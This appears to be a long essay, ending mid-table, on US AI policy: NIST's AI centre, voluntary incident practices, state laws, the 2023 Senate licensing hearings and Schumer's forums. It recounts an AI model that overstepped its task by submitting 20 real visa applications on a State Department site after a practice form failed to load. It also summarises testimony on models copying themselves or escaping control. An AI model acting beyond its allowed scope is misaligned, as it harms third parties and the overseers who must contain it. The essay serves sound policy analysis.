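The draft on dual-use foundation models dealt more directly with frontier models. In it, NIST advised developers to anticipate misuse before building a model, protect the weights from theft and delay release until they had managed the risk. NIST issued the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the order. The revocation ended the government's duty to carry out section 4.1, but it did not withdraw the documents. Companies could still follow the guidance, which had always been voluntary.

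### NIST's AI centre

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, a centre within NIST for testing advanced models and writing guidance on their safety. No statute had created it, and it had no director until February 2024. It could not require companies to hand over models, so it relied on their consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release.

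The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026, the president directed the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By mid-October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

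The centre has kept testing models through these changes, but the influence of its results is uncertain. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a commentary from mid-2026, says the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but nobody in the government or at the frontier companies is legally required to listen to it. The centre had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration imposed export controls on them, but the tests seem to have had little effect on the decision. In June 2026, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. This removed another way for the centre to influence companies, because customers and journalists could no longer read the results.

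CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report of 12 October 2026 that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could give the centre's findings more weight in government decisions, but it would not require developers to submit their models.

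### The incident practices of October 2026

The centre's latest guidance deals with AI agents that act outside their instructions while a company is training or testing them. It grew out of the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for work with industry so that standards and response teams for security incidents also cover AI, as quoted in NIST slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026). More than 400 people then took part in a workshop, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Some warned that automated attacks and agent failures could happen too fast for human responders to react.

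On 16 October 2026, NIST published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to the trade site ExecutiveGov, they cover five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The guidance recommends that developers watch for unexpected activity by AI agents, shut it down, confirm that the agents are contained before letting them resume work, and notify the government.

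A recent case shows what these practices are for. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts how Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Monitoring of the kind NIST recommends might have caught the first application, and a containment check might have prevented those in August.

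Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Hoefer dates that assignment to the day before NIST published its voluntary practices, so companies received a White House demand and NIST guidance on much the same subject. The demand is binding only if a statute or contract supports it, but a company may find it unwise to refuse, especially if it wants government business or fears export controls.

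### Money

Before the centre existed, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was asking Congress to spend more on NIST. *An AI Policy Tool for Today*, which it posted on 20 April 2023, proposed raising NIST's annual AI funding by $15 million above the fiscal 2023 level, including $5 million that NIST had itself requested. Anthropic argued that regulators cannot hold a model to a safety threshold without a way to measure its safety, that the field had no widely agreed methods for doing so, and that funding for NIST's AI work had stagnated.

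Anthropic had a commercial interest in this because it expected measurement to increase public trust and create a market for certification. But the argument about measurement is sound, because NIST could hardly tell the travel company how many test questions were enough, or tell a frontier developer when a catastrophic risk was present, while experts disagreed about how to measure either.

In March 2024, Congress settled a 2024 budget that set aside up to $10 million for the new centre and cut NIST's total budget by about a tenth. FedScoop reports that the centre received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026. According to Transformer, the British government's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much funding and more than three times the staff.

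In July 2026 Kratsios told a House hearing that the centre could use more resources, because the experts it needs can earn far more in private companies. The House science committee had already approved a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish the centre in statute and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thought the centre needed closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact figure. Even with $100 million, the centre could only run tests and give advice that companies would be free to ignore.

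### Contracts and reasonable care

Voluntary guidance can gain legal force when someone who can create a legal duty refers to it. In the simplest case, a buyer writes a NIST document into a contract. The supplier then has a duty to the buyer to follow it, and the buyer can sue if the supplier doesn't.

The federal government already makes some of NIST's cybersecurity guidance binding. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* cites Special Publication 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Contractors must implement it under federal purchasing rules and under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. The government had no comparable general rule for the AI RMF in 2023, and a bill to make agencies use the framework reached the Senate only in November.

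Private companies could write the framework into their contracts from the day NIST published it. But a supplier can follow it in many ways, so a travel company buying a model would do better to name the tests it wants from the developer, the results it will accept and the notice it expects before the model changes. Few of the contract's useful terms would then come from NIST.

Guidance can also matter in negligence cases, where the injured person has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. Courts often look at published guidance and industry practice to decide what was reasonable. Barrett and colleagues expected that courts or insurers might treat sensible use of the AI RMF as part of due care in high-stakes settings, as companies already use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to show that they take care over security.

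The customer who missed her holiday could argue that the travel company never tested its system in conditions like those of its real use, as NIST recommends. If the company had done so, it could offer its test records in defence. Neither argument would settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless.

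This route was open in 2023 because negligence law needed no new act, but no court appears to have judged a company's care by the AI RMF in the eleven months after NIST published it. Lawyers still expect someone to try something similar with NIST's other work. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* describes a non-binding draft on AI and cybersecurity as a possible benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. This is a prediction from a source that advises companies on such risks, but it gives companies a reason to keep records of what they did and why.

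### The plan for critical infrastructure

Biden's order contained a more ambitious plan for turning the framework into law. Section 4.3 gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to incorporate the AI RMF, where appropriate, into safety guidelines for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water and banking whose failure would seriously harm the country. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, White House officials were to coordinate steps by other agencies to mandate them, or suitable parts of them, through regulation or other means.

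To make the guidance mandatory, each agency would have needed its own statutory power over the industry, and normally a round of public comment. The order encouraged independent regulators, which have more freedom from presidential control, to consider doing the same. Any such requirement would have applied to companies that run infrastructure, and would have affected frontier developers mainly through customers who wanted evidence about the models they were buying.

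In 2023 all of this was still a plan. Homeland Security published its guidelines on 29 April 2024, which set the next deadline at 25 December. Trump revoked the order 26 days after that deadline. An agency that had proposed a rule that day would normally still have been taking comments when the order was revoked.

### State laws and the revision of the framework

No state had given the framework legal effect by the end of 2023, but state legislatures have since gone further than the federal government in doing so. They had a model in a 2018 Ohio cybersecurity law, which gives companies that suffer a data breach a legal defence if their security programme reasonably conforms to one of several recognised frameworks, including NIST's.

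Colorado applied the idea to AI in a May 2024 act on systems that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. As enacted, it required companies using these systems to have a risk-management programme, and the AI RMF was one of the standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. A company also had a defence if it found and fixed a violation through its own testing or review and otherwise complied with the latest version of the framework. In August 2025, the legislature could not agree on changes to the act and postponed its start from February to June 2026, leaving the future of these provisions uncertain.

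Texas passed its own act in June 2025, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits a fairly short list of practices, including developing AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Companies don't have to use the profile, but they may lose this defence if they use no such framework. NIST wrote the profile under Biden's order, which had been revoked five months before the Texas governor signed the act.

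Unlike those two acts, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was written to address catastrophic risks from frontier models. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The act doesn't name the AI RMF, and developers can decide how much of NIST's work to adopt. But once they publish a framework, they must follow it or face a civil penalty.

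State laws that refer to the "latest" or "most recent" version of a NIST document give the federal government some influence over state law. If NIST changes the text, it changes what a company must do to earn the defence, without a vote in the state legislature. The 12 risks in the generative AI profile include threats to the integrity of information, harmful bias and environmental damage, which are close to the subjects that NIST was told to remove from the AI RMF in the AI Action Plan. If NIST made the same changes to the profile, a company could stop working on those risks and still qualify for the defence in Texas.

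NIST was still revising the framework in August 2026, more than a year after the White House asked for the changes, and it appears to have published no new version by December. Version 1.0 therefore remains the current text, and companies that want the Texas defence can still rely on the July 2024 profile.

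## The 2023 Senate hearings and the proposal to license developers

NIST's guidance left the decision to release a model with the company that built it, but in 2023 a Senate panel considered giving the government a role in that decision. The Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held hearings on AI on 16 May, 25 July and 12 September, and at each one at least one witness asked Congress to require licenses for advanced AI. In September the panel's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, made licensing the first item in their outline for an AI law.

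The only legal duty that anyone took on at the hearings was the witnesses' oath to tell the truth.

### What a licence would require

A licensing rule bars developers from building or releasing a covered model without a regulator's permission. The regulator can refuse, attach conditions or withdraw the licence later. Senator Lindsey Graham compared this to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Other proposals at the hearings would have restricted developers less.

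| Rule | What the company must do | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Get a regulator's permission first | The regulator, by refusing |
| Registration | Tell the government about itself or its model | Nobody, once the company has filed |
| Audit | Let an outsider check the model against a standard | Nobody, unless another rule makes passing compulsory |
| Rules on specific uses | Meet set duties when using AI for, say, hiring | A regulator or court, for that use only |

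A licence can cover a company, as a bank charter does, or a single product, as the approval of a new medicine does. It can be required before training or only before release. If it is required only before release, the developer has already spent the money on training and has a strong reason to argue with a refusal.

### The hearing of 16 May

Blumenthal opened the first hearing with a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his Senate speeches. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation.

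Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licensing and testing for models above a threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy pressed for specifics, Altman said that a new agency should license any effort above a certain scale and be able to revoke the licence. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether they could copy themselves and escape into the wild. Independent experts would audit the results.

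Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define the models it covered. Altman thought the easiest approach was a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but he preferred to list dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or behaviour and helping to create new biological agents. A compute threshold is simple to apply because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Defining models by their capabilities follows the danger more closely, but nobody can be sure whether a model has those capabilities until someone has built and tested it.

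Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the scheme for when developers approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, rather than for what models could do at the time. The rule OpenAI was asking for might therefore not yet have covered any of its own products, which made the request a smaller concession than it seemed.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longstanding critic of the field's methods, worried more about systems already in use. He described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. He feared that such systems would give bad medical advice and produce persuasive lies on a scale that could threaten elections. He wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration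 (FDA) carries out for medicines, in which the developer must show that the benefits outweigh the harms. He also asked for an agency that could recall products and for more funding for safety research.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Under her "precision regulation", the strictest rules would apply to the uses that posed the greatest risk to people. Companies would assess those uses for bias and other impacts, and tell consumers when they were dealing with a machine. She named misleading content and election misinformation among the dangers. When Graham asked whether companies should need a licence to produce such tools, she said "some of them, potentially, yes", but she did not think the country needed a new agency. Later she told Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine the need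 for one.

Hirono saw a problem with Montgomery's approach. The same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a law that lists risky uses does little to regulate a general model until someone uses it in one of those ways. Rules on uses work best where an identifiable company makes a familiar kind of decision, such as granting credit. They do less to stop an unidentified person who uses a model to commit a crime, because that person is already ignoring the law.

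### The hearing of 25 July

Four days before this hearing, seven companies had made voluntary safety promises at the White House, and Blumenthal called those promises unspecific and unenforceable. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) presented Anthropic, the company he runs, as aiming to lead by example in making AI safer. But he said at the hearing that private action would not be enough (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*).

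Amodei spoke mainly about biological weapons. Some steps in making them depend on specialised knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months studying with biosecurity experts whether AI could supply this knowledge. It found that the tools of 2023 could fill in some of the steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that models might fill in all the missing steps within two or three years. He told the senators to plan for this to happen in 2025 or 2026, with some chance that it would happen in 2024.

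He wanted new models to pass safety tests before the public could use them, including tests by third parties and by the government's national security experts. He also asked Congress to protect the supply of chips and the security of trained models, and to fund research on measurement. He did not call his testing scheme a licence, and he had no preference between a new agency and existing ones. Still, a company that can't release a model until the government is satisfied with the tests effectively needs the government's permission.

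Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal who helped develop the methods behind modern AI, was more concerned with loss of control. He warned that an AI system could develop strategies that conflict with human values, and he thought AI might reach human level within a few years or a few decades. He asked for people and organisations to be licensed and required to evaluate and reduce possible harm. He estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely, but he didn't explain how he reached that figure, so it mostly shows how much he thought rules could do. Because some risk would remain, he also wanted non-profit laboratories in several allied countries to research defences against rogue AI.

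Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had worked for a decade on how people can keep control of machines more capable than they are. He argued that nobody knows what objectives a large language model has picked up from imitating human text. He supported a national agency, licensing and outside testing. He also proposed a kill switch for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself, and mandatory recall of systems that break certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons.

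### The September framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act on 8 September. Its first part called for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control the quality of its data and report serious incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules.

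The framework would also let the oversight body and injured people sue companies over breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms. Congress would make clear that AI companies could not rely on Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries. Developers would have to disclose essential facts about their models' training data, accuracy and limits, users would be told when they were dealing with AI, and the oversight body would keep a public database of models and failures. The final part covered personal data, children and the right to have a human review a decision.

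The senators' proposal was an outline, not a bill, so no committee could vote to send it to the Senate floor, and it bound nobody. It lacked details that a statute would need, such as a definition of "sophisticated", the tests a model had to pass and the penalty for releasing one without a licence. It was also unclear whether companies would need a licence at all, because the text under the heading about licensing said only that they should have to register with the oversight body. Under a registration requirement alone, a company could have released a model that the regulator thought dangerous. By naming GPT-4, the senators included a model that Altman's proposal in May had apparently left out.

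According to Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, Blumenthal called the framework a blueprint at the hearing on 12 September, invited criticism, and hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, praised the framework and endorsed licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, under an independent agency. He stressed the risk of AI controlling critical infrastructure, such as an electrical grid or water supply, and thought these systems needed a "safety brake" that would let people shut them down.

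William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less enthusiastic, saying that existing law already governed many uses of AI and that high-risk sectors could face stricter licensing where necessary. He dismissed uncontrollable AGI as science fiction and argued that no nation or company controlled a choke point in AI development, so developers abroad would continue their work whatever Congress did.

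Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called the usual remedies of audits, assessments and certifications half measures. He said companies turn them into box-checking while they continue to exploit people's data and labour. In his written testimony, he asked for rules on how companies design AI, duties of loyalty to the people who use it, and outright bans on some practices. His criticism also applies to licensing, since a regulator could easily license companies just for having the right paperwork.

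### Premise one: some models could cause grave harm

The argument for licensing depends on four premises: some models could cause grave harm, tests can find the danger before release, a regulator can judge the results, and lawsuits afterwards would come too late.

Dally objected to the first by arguing that people will always decide how much power to give an AI system. But people can decide carelessly, or misjudge what a system will do with the power. Marcus gave the example of Auto-GPT, a tool that gives a model access to the internet and to source code. Other programmers built it a few weeks after OpenAI let ChatGPT work with outside software. Amodei thought such tools were ineffective in 2023 but a worrying sign of where the field was going. The attack on Hugging Face three years later supports his concern.

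The case for licensing doesn't depend on loss of control, since deliberate misuse could also do grave harm. Amodei's forecast about biological weapons came partly true. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic was judging its own product, and it did not establish that the model had the ability Amodei had predicted. The danger would be hard to call imaginary after that, but it concerns the most capable models and doesn't justify licensing most AI systems.

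### Premise two: tests can find the danger before release

Amodei himself made the best objection to this premise. He said the science of testing was in its infancy and that developers could not easily find all of a model's bad behaviour without first releasing it widely. He warned that without better measurement, regulation would become a rubber stamp.

Suppose a model gives usable help with a weapon in one of every 100,000 conversations. A tester who tries 10,000 conversations at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. If 100 million people then have one conversation each, the model will fail about 1,000 times. Skilled testers do better than random testing because they know where to look. Blumenthal contrasted Anthropic's use of leading biosecurity experts with another company's use of graduate students for the same task. Both approaches would have satisfied a law that required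 "testing" without saying who should do it.

Marcus proposed limiting the scale of early releases. In the example, a release to one million people would produce about ten failures, and the company might notice them before the other 99 million had access. Amodei wanted a recall power for the same reason, along with tests that change as researchers learn more. Russell hoped eventually for mathematical guarantees. He said nuclear regulators once required reactor designers to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and later raised this to 10 million years. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a large language model, because researchers don't understand well enough how one works internally.

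A regulator could have justified refusing a licence if the tests available in 2023 revealed a danger in a model. But a model could still be dangerous when the tests found nothing, so the regulator would have had to be careful not to claim that the models it licensed were safe.

### Premise three: a regulator can judge the results

Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the new rules, and Altman said he loved his current job. An agency would have had to recruit from a small group of people, most of whom already had well-paid jobs. Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, said that Congress could create ten new agencies, but "you guys will run circles around them" if they lacked money and scientific expertise.

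Russell estimated that about $10 billion a month was going into companies working on AGI, roughly ten times the National Science Foundation's rate of spending and more than any regulator could match. He proposed making the companies do more of the work. If a company had to withdraw a faulty product until it could prove that the fault would never recur, it would have a strong reason to understand its own system. The FDA model that Marcus favoured is similar, because the applicant must make the case for its product and the agency looks for flaws in that case. Reviewing a case takes less expertise than building the product, though the agency still needs enough to recognise a misleading test.

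Hawley objected that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate, a problem called regulatory capture. Marcus warned of rules so burdensome that only the biggest companies could comply. The burden on smaller companies would depend on where Congress set the threshold for requiring a licence. A licence that cost $5 million in tests and paperwork would add 5% to the cost of a model that takes $100 million to train, Bengio's rough figure for a large one, but would double the cost of a $5 million model.

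Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders, and that smaller companies and researchers needed room to work. A high licensing threshold would achieve this at first, but the leaders could later lobby to lower it. Blumenthal thought private lawsuits were a good check on regulatory capture, since an injured person can sue even if the agency has grown too close to the industry. Neither measure would have addressed Hawley's larger worry that two or three corporations would control AI, because a regulator can supervise powerful companies through licensing without reducing their power.

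### Premise four: lawsuits come too late

In May, Hawley asked the witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He wanted Congress to give anyone harmed by generative AI a right to sue in federal court. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of litigation is a powerful tool, and asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion.

Whether licensing or lawsuits work better depends on the size of the harm. A lawsuit works well for the customer in the earlier example who missed her holiday because of a chatbot's mistake, since a court can value her loss and the company can pay it. But if a company worth $10 billion releases a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. The company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million, a hundredth of the expected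 harm. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, but no insurer could pay $1 trillion either. Lawsuits are still useful against harms that a regulator failed to foresee, so the senators had a good reason to include both remedies in their framework.

Deciding whether to require licenses is harder for open models, whose weights anyone can download. In Hendrix's transcript, Amodei pointed out that a developer loses control of a model after releasing its weights, so the case for prior permission is strongest for these models. But refusing permission also has serious drawbacks, because researchers and small companies build on open models, and Dally argued that wide access keeps a few powerful firms from controlling AI. A regulator would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for the research it allowed, so it would probably refuse too often.

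Bengio, who had supported open source throughout his career, said that only a tiny minority of open code was dangerous, but he wanted governments to prevent further releases of large pre-trained models. Amodei saw room for open releases of small and medium-sized models and thought the risks of those already public were relatively limited. In April 2024 four other senators, including Republican Mitt Romney and Democrat Jack Reed, proposed a tiered licence. A low-risk frontier model could qualify for open release, while a riskier one could go only to vetted customers. This is a sensible answer to the objection, but it requires even more of the tests, which would have to sort models into tiers.

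### A small model trained for a dangerous task

Altman acknowledged in May that a smaller model could still cause great harm. Open models pose a difficulty because other people can fine-tune them, or train them further on a narrow task. Bengio pointed out that fine-tuning costs very little compared with the original training.

Meta had released its Llama 2 models a week before the July hearing. The smallest has 7 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, which gives about 8 × 10^22 operations. Hawley and Blumenthal later used a threshold of 10^26 operations in a bill, more than 1,000 times that total. Fine-tuning the model on another 100 million tokens would take about 4 × 10^18 operations, which adds almost nothing. A rule based on compute would therefore miss a version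 fine-tuned to help design a toxin.

A rule based on capabilities would cover the model, since help with biological agents was one of Altman's examples. But the regulator would learn of it only if its developer applied for a licence, and someone who wanted a weapon would not. The burden would fall mainly on applicants such as an honest start-up with a similar tool for designing medicines. The September framework might have covered both tools as high-risk uses, but the senators had not defined the term.

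Something close to this had already happened. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed their own drug-design software to reward toxicity. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and doing so would have required chemicals, equipment and skill. But they had built the software for a legitimate purpose, and it was far smaller than a frontier model.

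Congress could require the original developer to test, before releasing a model's weights, how easily others could adapt it for dangerous uses. That would help with large open models, but to cover a model as small as the smallest Llama 2, Congress would have to set the licensing threshold so low that many universities and start-ups would need licences too. Licensing suits the few companies that train the largest models. For small models, Congress would do better to regulate the companies that sell dangerous chemicals and made-to-order DNA, because a check on the buyer works whichever model the buyer used.

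### Licensing after 2023

Blumenthal had hoped Congress would turn the framework into law by the end of 2023, but it did not do so then or in the following two years. Altman changed his position. In May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. In 2023 he had warned that regulation might slow American companies enough for China to make faster progress, but he still wanted the licences.

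Hawley and Blumenthal introduced an actual bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over information about their models on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill has the definite threshold and penalty that the 2023 framework lacked. But it is closer to compulsory testing than to licensing, because developers comply by taking part and supplying the information, and the bill doesn't clearly require them to pass the tests. Congress had not passed it by October 2026.

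The executive order on AI that President Trump signed in June 2026 excluded licensing. The administration did place export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that summer. Such controls usually work through licences, but they govern where a company may send its technology, not whether it may build a model.

On 9 September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. These would not have to include a licence, since Congress could require companies to report incidents or submit to audits and still let them release what they liked. Three days later Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the frontier companies, and Anthropic committed to accepting them. Such evaluators could give a regulator much better evidence than it would have had in 2023, but under a voluntary arrangement they have no legal power to stop a release.

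## The Senate forums and the bills introduced in 2023

While Blumenthal and Hawley worked on licensing, Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, ran a broader effort to prepare AI legislation. He announced a set of principles in June 2023 and then held nine private meetings with outside experts. Before he finished, other members of Congress introduced dozens of bills.

### The SAFE Innovation framework

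Schumer presented his principles on 21 June at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. His office published the speech as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He called innovation the "north star" and named four conditions for pursuing it safely, whose initials spell SAFE. Security meant keeping hostile states and criminals from misusing American AI, and protecting workers whose jobs it threatened. Accountability covered the exploitation of children and addicts, racial bias in hiring, and credit and payment for artists. Foundations meant democracy, especially elections, which he feared fabricated videos could discredit as early as 2024. Explainability meant that users should be able to learn why a system gave one answer rather than another.

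Schumer thought explainability might be the hardest of the four. He wanted companies to give users a simple account of each answer and where it came from, without having to reveal their algorithms. No developer of a large language model could have met a strict version of this requirement in 2023. A model could produce a plausible explanation on request, but nobody could check that the explanation matched the computation behind the answer.

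The framework was not legislative text, as Good Morning America (2023) noted, so it bound nobody. Committee chairs would still have to propose the bills, according to Axios (2023). Schumer left open how much the government should intervene and how to balance private AI systems against open ones, and hoped that experts would help Congress answer these questions.

### Nine private meetings

Schumer called the meetings AI Insight Forums. He hosted them with Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young.

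| Date in 2023 | Subject |
|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening session |
| 24 October | Innovation |
| 1 November | The workforce; high-impact uses such as health care and lending |
| 8 November | Elections and democracy; privacy and liability |
| 29 November | Transparency, explainability and copyright |
| 6 December | Long-term risks and doomsday scenarios; national security |

In his June speech, Schumer argued that hearings alone would not be enough. At a hearing, senators each ask questions for five minutes, often on unrelated subjects. Congress had decades of experience with labour and health care but almost none with AI, and he feared the technology would have changed by the time it acted. He hoped to do "years of work in a matter of months" by bringing together people with opposing views. The committees would still hold hearings and write the laws.

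The first forum drew 22 guests, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and more than 65 senators, who were not free to ask questions. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, reports that every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI. Some wanted a new agency to do it, while others preferred existing bodies such as NIST. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican who had expected little from the day, said she learned a lot.

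Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, called closed sessions for technology giants a terrible precedent and asked why the organisers had shut out the press. Privacy can encourage frankness, and guests at the fourth forum did speak more freely than witnesses usually do at hearings. But several of these companies had sent executives to testify in public that year, so they evidently didn't need privacy to take part.

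The forums were only partly secret. The hosts asked guests for written statements of up to five pages, many guests published theirs, and Schumer's office released his opening and closing remarks. But the public could not see the discussion, which was the reason for holding the forums, so it was hard to check the points of agreement that Schumer announced at the end. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023), on the national security forum, he listed more funding for the defence AI industry as an area of consensus. Miller reports that one guest, the union president Matthew Biggs, had objected to "throwing billions of dollars out the window" and asked for strict oversight of the spending.

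The choice of guests probably made that consensus easier to reach. Most of the 21 people at the national security forum came from technology, defence or related fields, alongside two civil-liberties groups and one union. About 60% of the guests at the opening session were public figures from large technology companies. Unions supplied 13 of the 127 guests at the first seven forums. Later sessions were more balanced, and only seven of the 16 guests at the fourth came from industry. But that session lasted two hours, leaving at most seven and a half minutes per guest. Dominique Harrison, a consultant on racial equity, said she had no time to return to discrimination in banking.

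Few senators kept attending until the end of the series. Two senators besides the four hosts attended the session on doomsday scenarios, and five attended the one on national security. Most senators attended only one or two forums, though Schumer could reasonably say that the series had educated the hosts and their staff.

### The doomsday session

Schumer opened the eighth forum by giving each of the 17 guests 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability they assigned to artificial general intelligence ending in disaster, and their "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, gave a figure in double digits. He told Miller that he did not care much whether the odds were those of a coin flip, two heads in a row or Russian roulette (50%, 25% or about 17%), because all were unacceptable. In *Written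 statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI.

Andrew Ng, who runs an investment fund for AI start-ups, took the opposite view. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), he described fears of catastrophe as "vastly overhyped". Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at a think tank that favours innovation, compared the danger to the fear that a particle accelerator would create a black hole. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar pointed out that breakthroughs often prompt claims that humanity has acquired a power it cannot control.

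Her history is a good reason to ask for evidence, but the comparison with accelerators is weak. Physicists could answer the fear about black holes because cosmic rays with more energy than any accelerator could produce had been striking the Earth for billions of years without harm. Nobody has a comparable record for machines more capable than people.

Stuart Russell, who had testified for licensing in July, rejected the question because, he said, the chance of disaster depends on what people decide to do, unlike the chance of rain. He also noticed that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. That is a reason to discount their opinions, but it doesn't refute their arguments, and people who have built careers on AI risk have their own reasons to think the risk is large. More usefully, Russell observed that none of the guests, including the many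 who denied the risk, claimed to know how to keep control of such a system.

Okezue Bell, president of the advocacy group Fidutam, thought dealing with discrimination and disinformation would help prevent larger disasters later. This may be true for some problems, since a company that tests carefully for one kind of failure has staff and habits that help with others. But dealing with those harms would do little about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

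In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), Schumer suggested that everyone could agree that, under certain conditions, competition among open-source developers might improve safety controls. Yoshua Bengio, one of the guests, had asked governments in July to prevent further releases of large pre-trained models. He may have accepted Schumer's conditions, but without a transcript, people who were not in the room cannot tell whether he did.

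Even with a shared estimate of p(doom), senators would still have had to decide which models a bill should cover, what tests it should require and who could stop a release. Some guests thought the session spent too little time on solutions. Afterwards, Rounds told reporters that it was time for the committees to step in, and Schumer promised to share next steps soon, according to Fortune (2023).

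### What the bills would have done

The committees already had plenty of bills to consider. The seven below show the main approaches, and each had sponsors from both parties.

| Aim | Bill | Lead sponsors | Introduced in 2023 | Who would have been affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study the problem | National AI Commission Act, H.R. 4223 | Lieu (D), Buck (R), Eshoo (D) | 20 June | A new commission and federal agencies |
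| Study the problem | AI Accountability Act, H.R. 3369 | Harder (D) | May | The Commerce Department |
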